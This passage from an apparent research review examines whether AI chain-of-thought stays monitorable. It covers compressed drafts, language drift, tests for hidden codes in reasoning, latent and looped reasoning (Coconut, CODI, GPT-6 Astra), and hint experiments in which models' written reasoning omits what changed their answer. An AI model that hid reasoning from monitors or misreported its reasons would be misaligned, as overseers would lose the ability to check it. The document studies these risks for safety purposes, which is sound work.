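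In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had models write each reasoning step in at most five words, and gave them handwritten examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.4% to 91.1%, while its output fell from 205 tokens to 44. Without written reasoning, it scored 53.3%, so the shorter version kept about nine tenths of the accuracy gain with about a fifth of the text.

Their most striking figure, a chain 7.6% as long as the original, comes from asking models whether statements about sports are plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output fell from 189 tokens to 14, and its accuracy rose from 93% to 97%. But it was already right 91% of the time when it answered in a single token, so there was little reasoning to compress.

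The method is also fragile. Without the handwritten examples, Claude's accuracy on GSM8K was 65.5% with drafts, compared with 90.4% with full chains and 61.9% with no written reasoning. Even with the examples, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 59% with full chains to 43% with drafts. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains too little text in this style, and expect fine-tuning on drafts to help.

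Results from 2026 suggest that training can shorten written reasoning much more than prompting can. Ramji and colleagues at IBM Research compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking mode switched off. The model solved 89.8% of MATH-500 with an average of 1,522 tokens after fine-tuning on full chains, and 88.6% with an average of 169 tokens after stepwise internalization. The same method didn't help IBM's 3-billion-weight Granite model, which ended up slightly below its starting accuracy.

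### Were the missing words redundant?

A model may be able to do without most of its written reasoning because the words were redundant and the shorter chain contains the same steps, or because it performs the missing steps in its activations instead of writing them out. Both explanations can apply to the same chain.

Xu and colleagues' own illustration helps to separate them. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did he give away? The full chain restates the story, explains that the answer is a difference, sets up a subtraction and works it out. The draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The bare answer is 8. This is what a reader can recover from each:

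| Step | In full | In shorthand | Answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The unknown is the number given away | written | clear from the question | not shown |
| 20 − x = 12 | written in words | written | not shown |
| x = 20 − 12 | written | written | not shown |
| The result is 8 | written | written | written |

The shorthand keeps everything that matters. On Emmons and colleagues' measures, it might be a little less legible, but its coverage should be about the same. A reader who sees only the answer can still work out that 20 − 12 is 8, but the model might have solved the problem differently, for example by counting up from 12 or remembering a similar puzzle.

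Shortened reasoning can leave out a step and still show that the model did it. Suppose a model is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and writes "462 = 3 × 147 + 21, so 21". It has skipped the division that produces 147. A reader who knows Euclid's method can restore that line, and can be fairly sure that the model worked out 147 somehow in its activations, since the number appears in neither the question nor any earlier text. If the model writes only "21", the reader no longer has that evidence.

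The most direct test for hidden steps would be to swap the missing value in the model's activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. An easier test is to give the shortened chain to a weaker model. If the weaker model can finish the problem as easily as with the full chain, the cuts removed padding. If only the original model can finish it, the original is probably filling the gaps internally, although the weaker model might just be confused by the style. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that reasoning should be assessed partly by how well weaker models can use it, because weaker models often do the monitoring.

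A third test replaces the missing text with filler. If accuracy recovers, the model needed more positions to compute in, and the specific words didn't matter.

Existing results suggest that shortening written reasoning removes words before it removes steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely fell when its chains shrank from 586 tokens to 189. Drafts like the one above show how this is possible, since they keep the equations and drop the story. With only 10 tokens, the model could write no steps, and its accuracy fell to 42%. For the questions it still answered correctly, any working the answer required happened in the activations, unless the model remembered or guessed the answer.

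Stepwise internalization is designed to hide steps, since it removes the written calculations and trains the model to get the answer without them. But Ramji and colleagues count the reasoning and the answer together, so some of the 169 tokens could be steps that the model moved from its reasoning into its answer.

A length penalty rewards both kinds of cut. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that reasoning without a written chain of thought improves as base models get better at prediction, so newer models can leave out more steps. Shortening can harm monitoring enough to need repair. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used further training to restore the monitorability of a model whose compressed chains had become harder to monitor.

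### Drift away from ordinary language

A chain can also become hard to read without getting shorter. In a well-known early example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on examples of good reasoning, and reported that its chains were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Adding a penalty for mixing languages made the chains more readable but reduced performance. The company fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on readable reasoning before the main reinforcement learning.

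Mixing languages is a mild problem for monitoring, because a human reader or monitor model that knows both languages loses little of the meaning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people also mix languages.

OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. One chain from o3, a reasoning model from 2025, contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The evaluation group METR found a passage in GPT-5's reasoning with the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which then continues normally with "Now final code steps". Odd wording can also be frequent, as in o3's reasoning on science questions, where the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text.

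Some of this probably came from training that wasn't aimed at improving reasoning. Researchers who examined o3 before its safety training report far less repetitive looping, although words had already begun to take on new meanings. In tests by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words usually made sense in context.

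Many users have seen a milder form, which is irritating but easy to translate. Sullivan and Koller's example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, means that only owners can merge.

Why does this happen? Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate particular chains, so a model that starts to write differently pays for it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer applies no such pressure. Sullivan and Koller make this precise by measuring drift as the distance between human writing and the model's:

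drift = average over prompts of [sum over all pairs of chain and answer of H × ln(H / M)]

H is the probability of a given chain and answer in human writing, and M is the probability that the model produces them. Supervised fine-tuning provably keeps drift below a fixed limit, while reinforcement learning on answers allows it to grow without limit. The proof establishes how much drift each kind of training permits, but it doesn't measure how far a model actually drifts.

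Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they suggest that at the frontier developers can't keep chains readable without losing performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as chains. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is about 1.2, and would rise to 3.0 if it were right 99.99% of the time with the same reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote people's mistaken reasoning and then gave the right answer, the reasoning would have to mean something new. That may be true for problems people get wrong, but a model could also write, in plain words, a correct argument that people rarely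 think of. They also don't establish how much drift a practical level of reward requires.

In these experiments, language drift appeared during reinforcement learning mainly on new kinds of tasks, where training couldn't just bring out skills the base model already had. Separate runs with the same starting model and data developed different language habits, so a model trained from the same starting point may be no better than any other reader at understanding reasoning that has drifted.

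### Does the strange text do any work?

Jose (2025) tested whether written reasoning stays readable in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Several reasoning models answered science questions from GPQA Diamond without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4o scored how illegible their chains of thought were. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 4.3, Alibaba's QwQ 3.8, and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output about 3.3. When Jose removed the illegible parts of chains, performance dropped considerably. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the model could use text that people couldn't read.

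In the same study, however, Jose drew 100 chains for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between how legible a chain was and whether its answer was correct. If gibberish were a more powerful language for reasoning, we might expect the less legible chains to be correct more often.

The scores themselves then came into question. Many companies run copies of DeepSeek-R1, and not all of them do it properly. Another researcher repeated the experiment with Jose's code but a different hosting company:

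| DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond | Original host | Second host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains that scored 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

With the second host, DeepSeek-R1 wrote readable chains and answered more accurately. On the questions where the original chains had been least legible, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. A badly configured model therefore probably caused much of the gibberish. Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models. Its author found that different grader models gave inconsistent scores, and suspected that the graders were marking down Chinese words that made sense in context.

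Jose still has a reasonable point that illegible text might help a model more than no text, even if readable text would help it more still. The removal test supports this only weakly, because it creates gaps in the reasoning that the model would never have left. Macar and colleagues showed with handwritten sentences that a model's reaction to an unnatural edit is weak evidence of how it uses its own text.

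Bad hosting can't explain why the reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 drifts from ordinary English, since OpenAI runs those models itself. People who have read a lot of reasoning text disagree about the cause. Some think OpenAI's training just happened to produce the drift, and point out that DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba and others have built capable reasoning models whose chains are close to ordinary English. Others think drift is the normal result of rewarding only answers, and that the other developers have limited it by training on the text of the chains. Anthropic did this directly for its earlier reasoning models, and its later ones learned from those models' chains. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how each developer trained its models.

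### Does readable wording hide anything?

Text that looks normal can also carry a private message. For example, a model might use a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list to mean another, then refer back to that choice later. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's first reasoning models, for this behavior.

Roger took 10,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning chains that led to correct answers in mathematics and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. The paraphrases changed the layout as well as the wording, for example turning "I'll start by figuring out" into "Let's determine". Roger then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. If the original wording had carried hidden information that helped with the mathematics, the copy trained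 on paraphrases should have done worse. On 1,500 test questions, the two copies did almost equally well. The same was true of several weaker base models.

The main worry is that paraphrasing might preserve the code. If the older model turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the new model could still learn from the distinction between lists and plain text. Roger also had chains paraphrased in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, and the results were only slightly worse. Based on how much the text changed, Roger assumed that paraphrasing had destroyed at least a fifth of any such code. If so, the code could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while having a chain at all added more than 50. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the accuracy lost is proportional to the share of the code destroyed, but it makes it unlikely that most of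 the reasoning happens in such a code.

For comparison, Roger tested two chains without reasoning, an empty one and one in which the model counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so extra positions alone couldn't replace the text. Roger also deleted words at random before fine-tuning. Deleting 5% of the words lowered performance slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, whether the text was original or paraphrased. Chain of Draft can remove 80% because the model chooses what to leave out, whereas random deletion removes numbers as readily as connecting words and trains the model to imitate text with missing words.

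A stricter version of the test would paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase rather than its own wording. Roger's attempts ran into trouble because asking the model to split its reasoning into blocks made its performance worse, even without paraphrasing.

These results come from one early model working on mathematics with a large token budget. A model under heavy pressure to be brief would benefit more from a code, and Roger agreed that the test would be worth repeating on shorter chains. Paraphrasing also can't detect steps that are missing from the text. If a chain leaves out the division that produces 147, a faithful paraphrase will leave it out too.

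### Reasoning in invented tokens

Ramji and colleagues replaced readable wording entirely with an abstract chain of thought. The model reasons in up to 128 tokens, drawn from a set of 64 that they added to its vocabulary. These tokens have names such as A, F and BB, and initially have no meaning.

The first stage of training teaches the model to use the abstract tokens. The model sees a question, a full chain of reasoning in words, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written chain, but the answer can't. Anything useful in the chain can reach the answer only through the abstract tokens, so the model has to learn to store it there. In the next step, the model generates abstract tokens from the question alone, without the written chain, and trains on them together with the correct answer. After three rounds of this training, reinforcement learning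 favours the abstract sequences that lead to good answers, as judged by gpt-oss-20b.

The table compares the result with other versions of Qwen3-8B. Token counts include the answer:

| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full chains in words, then reinforcement learning | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 51.5%, 1,382 | 25.6%, 9,343 |
| Abstract chains, both stages | 90.8%, 144 | 50.5%, 174 | 24.4%, 3,438 |
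| Abstract chains, reinforcement learning only | 82.0%, 118 | 41.9%, 142 | 18.9%, 2,849 |

On MATH-500, this shortens the text by a factor of 11.6 and lowers accuracy by less than two points. But much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the abstract tokens. Ramji and colleagues also trained a version with 128 identical pause tokens before its answer. It solved 78.6% of MATH-500 with an average of 142 tokens, which leaves about 14 for the answer. The invented language therefore adds about 12 points over the pause tokens.

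Some of those points depend on the order of the tokens, since shuffling the abstract sequence lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. This suggests the sequence works at least partly like a language. Some tokens also became far more common than others, much as words do, and token F came to dominate. Nobody has worked out what F means. Part of the content may be in the activations above the tokens rather than in the sequence.

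In the AIME column, the model produced 3,438 tokens per problem. The abstract chain can't exceed 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of these must have been ordinary output after the chain ended. On hard problems the model apparently went back to working things out in words, in the part of its response meant for the answer.

Ramji and colleagues describe the abstract sequence as a middle ground because it leaves a visible record that researchers can analyze, but for a human reader it is closer to having no record. Under Redwood Research's rule, the new tokens don't count as readable, so a full abstract chain is one unreadable computation spanning more than a hundred forward passes.

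## What changes when a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

The invented tokens in Ramji and colleagues' abstract chains mean nothing to a human reader, but the model still picks each one from a list of 64. A latent reasoning model passes a vector from one reasoning step to the next instead of picking a token. In an ordinary transformer, a result can return to the bottom layer only as a token. Researchers have found several ways around this limit, and some leave much more text to read than others.

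### Coconut and CODI

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024). Let h(t) be the top layer's vector at position t, and e(k) the learned vector for token k. Then:

ordinary model: next input = e(k), where k is the token drawn after h(t)

Coconut: next input = h(t)

A marker token switches the model to reasoning in vectors. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker switches it back, and it writes its answer in words. Like tokens, the vectors produce keys and values that later positions can use. A reader sees only the two markers, with nothing between them. The number of vectors doesn't indicate how hard the problem was, because the developer sets it in advance. The tests described below used six vectors, so an unwritten chain of steps could pass through all the model's layers seven times.

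A pretrained model has never received its own top-layer vector as input, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, they would first train the model on the complete three-line solution. They would then replace the first line with a vector and train the model to predict the other two lines and the answer. In later stages they would replace the second line, then the third. This resembles stepwise internalization, except that a vector takes the place of each deleted step. They score the model only on the remaining text, so it has no direct target for the vectors.

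CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more guidance during training than Coconut does. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains that CODI trains a model that reasons in words alongside one that reasons in vectors, and pulls their hidden states at a key token closer together. A small extra network also transforms h(t) before it is fed back into the model. Neither change lets a reader see more of the reasoning than they could with Coconut.

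### Designs that keep some of the text

Soft Thinking, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), requires no training. Instead of drawing one token, it averages the vectors of the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = sum over tokens k of p(k) × e(k)

If the model gives 147 a probability of 0.9 and 157 a probability of 0.1, the next input is 0.9 times the vector for 147 plus 0.1 times the vector for 157. Anyone running the model can print each mixture as a list of tokens and weights. The top tokens from each step, read in order, give a rough written version of the reasoning.

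A looped transformer sends a vector back to a lower layer while the model is still working on the same token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice for every token. This gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. Looping saves memory for weights, but each extra pass takes as much computation as new layers would and needs its own keys and values.

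Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) took this much further in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has 3.5 billion weights, with two layers at the start, four shared layers in the middle and two at the end. If s(r) is the vector after r loops and x is the output of the first two layers:

s(r+1) = shared layers[mix of s(r) and x]

With 32 loops, the vector passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model chooses a token. With 64 loops, it passes through 260. The number of loops varied during training, so a user can choose it afterwards. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, performance levelled off after about eight loops, while performance on school mathematics and programming improved with more. The model can still write a normal chain of thought, but it can do much more computation before choosing each token.

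Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer (2026) also writes ordinary tokens, but feeds the previous top-layer vector back in along with each one:

next input = gate[h(t), e(k)]

The gate is a learned function that combines the two. A reader sees the same kind of text as before, but the text is no longer the only way for information to return to the bottom layer. Unlike in a simple looped model, an unwritten chain of dependent steps can continue from token to token for the whole response. Opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues define it, therefore grows with the response's length, and this design could make the text less necessary than the other designs that keep it.

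According to Raschka's summary, a base model with 1 billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 with this feedback, and its accuracy stayed the same or improved. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether additional ordinary layers would also shorten the reasoning, and their experiment doesn't show whether the shorter text was less faithful.

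### Following several branches at once

A vector could in principle represent several possibilities at once, which researchers call superposition. The usual example is finding a path through a network. Hao and colleagues turned this into a test called ProsQA, in which a model follows chains of statements such as "Every dax is a wug" to work out which of two categories something belongs to. Many of the chains are dead ends.

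Suppose arrows lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E and from E to F. A separate arrow leads from G to H. Can you get from A to F, or to H? A written chain might try A → B → D, find a dead end, go back and then find A → C → E → F. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a model could follow both branches together. Give each node a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Then:

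thought 1 = (a + b + c) / √3

thought 2 = (a + b + c + d + e) / √5

thought 3 = (a + b + c + d + e + f) / √6

Thought n contains every node you can reach from A in n steps or fewer. To form the next thought, the model uses attention to compare the current one with the starting points of all the arrows at once, and copies in the endpoints of those that match. To answer, the model takes the dot product of thought 3 with each candidate's vector, which is 1/√6, or about 0.41, for F and zero for H.

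Zhu, Hao and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this problem with D continuous thoughts, where D is the network's diameter, the number of steps on the shortest route between its two most distant nodes. The best method they know of that uses written tokens needs a number of them that grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a network with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, that is 10 continuous thoughts compared with on the order of 10,000 tokens.

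This doesn't rule out a better written method. The vectors also have to get wider as the network grows, because vectors of d numbers can point in at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. And the proof shows only that suitable weights exist; a model may learn an easier way to get the right answers during training.

### Do trained models keep the branches open?

Hao and colleagues believed Coconut was doing this kind of search on ProsQA because its vectors, when converted to tokens, revealed several nodes along the way. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested the idea on an unmodified model using Soft Thinking, a fine-tuned Coconut model, and small models trained from scratch.

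The unmodified model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, worked on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. At every fiftieth step, the researchers replaced the mixed input with the vector for its top token alone and compared the activations from the two inputs at several layers. The activations were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers conclude that the model reduces the mixture to a single reading within the first few layers.

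However, the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 1.2 equally likely tokens (e^0.18). The more even mixtures were typically of prepositions or punctuation marks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore mixed random tokens in equal parts and fed the mixtures to Qwen2-1.5B. Its predictions still narrowed to a few tokens, but mostly in the last layers. When they replaced the model's trained parameters with random ones, the predictions didn't narrow at all, which suggests that pretraining teaches models to settle on one token. This test doesn't show whether the middle layers can compute anything useful from a real mixture.

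The Coconut result is more damaging. A fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with its six latent vectors and 96.6% with none. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted the vectors to tokens, the final answer dominated from the first step onward. In a model that reasoned in text, the next node on the path dominated until the end, when the answer took over. Coconut had apparently found the answer while processing the question, then copied it from vector to vector.

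Small models trained from scratch with latent vectors behaved differently. This is their accuracy on a simplified ProsQA, in percent:

| Layers | Without latent vectors | With |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13.8 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 80.7 |
| 12 | 63.0 | 61.6 |

In the two-layer model, the vectors favoured the correct next node but left considerable probability on its neighbours, as the theory predicts. The scores without vectors probably exaggerate how much the vectors matter. If each question still offered two candidates, guessing would give 50%, so removing the vectors must have disrupted the model as well as deprived it of information. The twelve-layer model gained nothing from its vectors and did worse than the small ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that models with more capacity are more likely to learn shortcuts, which counts against the idea that superposition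 will emerge by itself as models grow.

### Accuracy compared with written reasoning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, except for one CODI model that they downloaded. They compared these with versions that wrote out their steps or answered immediately. The mathematics problems come from GSM8k-Aug, an expanded set of school problems whose solutions consist only of equations. Accuracy is in percent:

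| Base model and method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, immediate answer | 16.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2, written steps | 41.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 33.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama, immediate answer | 30.1 | 87.8 |
| Llama, written steps | 59.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama, Coconut | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| Llama, CODI | 56.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics, CODI did about as well as written reasoning, using 12 or 13 tokens instead of about 30. Coconut did much worse, although its score with Llama was about ten points below a published one. On ProsQA, both latent methods did better than written reasoning.

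But the ProsQA advantage doesn't seem to come from the vectors. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended reasoning early, the latent models rarely needed any vectors to reach the same answer, while the models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98% of their written steps. The latent models had also learned from worked solutions, which the models that answered immediately had never seen. To remove this difference, they trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors. On ProsQA, Coconut's vectors made no difference compared with an immediate answer, and CODI's changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

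In mathematics, these models scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher with written reasoning than with latent reasoning in every case. Compared with answering immediately, latent reasoning ranged from 2.4 points worse to 5.9 points better. That gain is surprisingly small, given that the separately trained CODI models scored more than 25 points higher than those that answered immediately. Perhaps training on worked solutions improved the immediate answers, or learning three modes at once made latent reasoning worse.

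All of these models are tiny by current standards, and a 30-token list of equations is far shorter than the chains of tens of thousands of tokens that reasoning models write. The experiments therefore can't rule out that latent reasoning would do better with more training and harder problems, but they give developers little reason to replace written reasoning.

The case for looping is stronger. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, compared looped and ordinary models with similar computation per token, numbers of weights and memory for keys and values. In experiments with models of up to 54 billion weights, it estimates that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss by about 7 to 18%. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that looping barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its multi-step mathematics, as we would expect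 from adding depth without adding weights.

### What happens when one vector is missing?

A model might do well without any latent vectors and still use them when they are there. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by setting one of the six vectors to zero, letting the model continue and counting how often its answer changed:

flip rate(t) = share of questions whose answer changes when vector t is zero

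The experiments used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-weight Llama and Qwen3-4B. On school mathematics, several models had flip rates of 10 to 20% or more. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the rates were mostly below 10%. Removing a vector from the middle of the sequence often had the largest effect, and stronger models changed their answers less.

The vectors therefore affect some answers, particularly in arithmetic, but most answers stay the same when any single vector is replaced with zeros. Some of the changes may come from the test itself, since the models don't normally receive a vector of zeros.

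Li and colleagues also disturbed individual steps and measured how much this changed the answer the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. In latent reasoning, the effects often skipped steps, and in Coconut they frequently went from an early vector straight to the last. So even if someone could translate all six vectors, the translations might not form an argument in which each line follows from the one before.

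In a further test, on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the researchers kept only the questions to which a model gave both answers over repeated runs. They scored each vector by the smaller of its two probabilities:

superposition score(t) = min[p(yes), p(no)]

The score is 0.5 when the answers are equally likely and zero when the model has ruled one out. When the researchers calculated the probabilities in the model's usual answer format, the scores were low from the start. When they had the model read the same vectors in a separate prompt, the scores were much higher and fell only at the last step. So the less likely answer seems to remain available inside the model after its output has settled on the other. This finding is weaker than Zhu, Hao and colleagues' parallel search, because the test doesn't show that the model did any further work on that answer.

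### Would whole thoughts be easier to read?

When a model reasons in words, a single thought may be spread across the activations at dozens of tokens. If a latent reasoning model packed each thought into one vector, researchers would have only a few vectors to decode. Latent reasoning might therefore be easier to interpret than the part of written reasoning that stays in the activations, even though reading it requires tools.

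Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results give this argument some support. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords that take 10 minutes each and eight sudokus that take 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's vectors to tokens, 30 came first in one vector, 40 in a later one and 70 in the last. These are the minutes she spends on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

To test this more widely, they searched the ten highest-ranked tokens of each vector for a complete correct solution. They allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps and accepted any of several valid solutions. They found a solution for 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut had answered correctly, and for 65 to 71% of those that the other three models had. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up only 2 to 8% of the time, so the matches weren't just chance.

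They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. It takes the top number in a vector, proposes a calculation that would produce it, and changes one of the numbers in the question to check whether the vector changes as predicted. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to.

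However, the vectors may be readable only because of how the models learned to produce them. Coconut's training replaces written reasoning steps with vectors, and CODI trains its vectors to match a model that reasons in words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method may not work on models with weaker ties to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning in pretraining. If training rewarded only correct answers, nothing would limit each vector to one thought or make the vector resemble a word.

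The successes also come from the easiest cases. The vectors revealed intermediate numbers but rarely operations such as addition, and a monitor would need to detect things that are much harder to define, such as an intention to deceive. The second method recovered solutions up to 62 percentage points less often when the answers were wrong. With Coconut, its recovery rate was also up to 49 points lower for Llama than for the smaller GPT-2. As with other probing results, decoding a solution doesn't prove that the model used it. Written reasoning doesn't prove this either, but anyone can read it without the model's weights.

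### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, says this covers part of the model's architecture. Looped models can write a chain of thought one token at a time, as Astra does, contrary to Kahn's claim that their only natural-language output is the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that reads these chains.

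OpenAI's Pachocki responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops some layers but considers this unconfirmed, because Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

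OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't blame the architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three other reasons: models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication, which developers have to supervise; they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports a similar view from Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the position paper on monitorability. This explanation fits the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability, but settling the question would require comparing versions of Astra with and without loops.

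A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But the comparison behind the estimate has several confounders, and according to the post, extra loops should help less than extra layers because they reuse the same weights.

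Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no further training. This can work, as it did with Geiping and colleagues' model. But according to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the same post, other looped models become unpredictable beyond the number of loops they trained with, and larger looped models have used fewer loops. ByteDance's Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion weights, uses two. Hundreds of loops per token may therefore be impractical, but nobody has published a test at Astra's scale.

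Limiting the loops per token doesn't necessarily limit how much unwritten reasoning can build up across tokens. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a memory-saving option in Geiping and colleagues' paper. Suppose a model runs ten loops but stores keys and values in only five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads loop 6's result from that slot. The model can then work on that result for a few more loops and pass it on in the same way, without ever writing it as text.

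OpenAI hasn't said how Astra stores its keys and values, so the post's author tested the model on long chains of simple calculations with reasoning switched off. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol before its success rate fell to half, and seven times as many as GPT-4. It remained about three times better than the other models on versions of the test designed to prevent statistical shortcuts. The result is consistent with shared storage, but better pretraining or ordinary looping could also explain it. One commenter thought OpenAI's public statements would be close to lies if Astra did share storage this way.

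Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to worried more about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. A useful standard would have to limit how far a result can travel without becoming text, because a limit on loops alone would allow both shared storage and the full-bandwidth design.

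## How often does written reasoning leave out what decided the answer?

The leading models still reason in words, but researchers usually can't tell whether the words leave out what decided the answer. The usual way around this is to add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and when it changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. An experimenter asks again, adding the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model now answers A, the added sentence presumably made the difference. The experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor, and repeats the test with many questions:

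mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Other hints are less obvious. The answer may appear in a metadata tag or in the code of a grading script. Black squares may also mark the correct option in a few worked examples but a wrong one in the real question.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, before there were reasoning models. According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the final answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

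In 2025, Anthropic tested how often reasoning models mention hints they are given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints like a professor's opinion 60% of the time and hints in a grading script 0% of the time, according to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Anthropic's paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also covered DeepSeek-R1, and Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates from that paper as low as 25%. Wang notes that reasoning models still seem to mention hints more often than other models do.

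These rates are less reliable than they look, because a model can switch answers by chance. In Anthropic's original setup, the hint gave the correct answer to a question that the model got wrong without it. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a hint experiment, those 16 answers would have looked like silent use of the hint. Anthropic later corrected for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has already ruled out two of them will guess right more often than this correction assumes.

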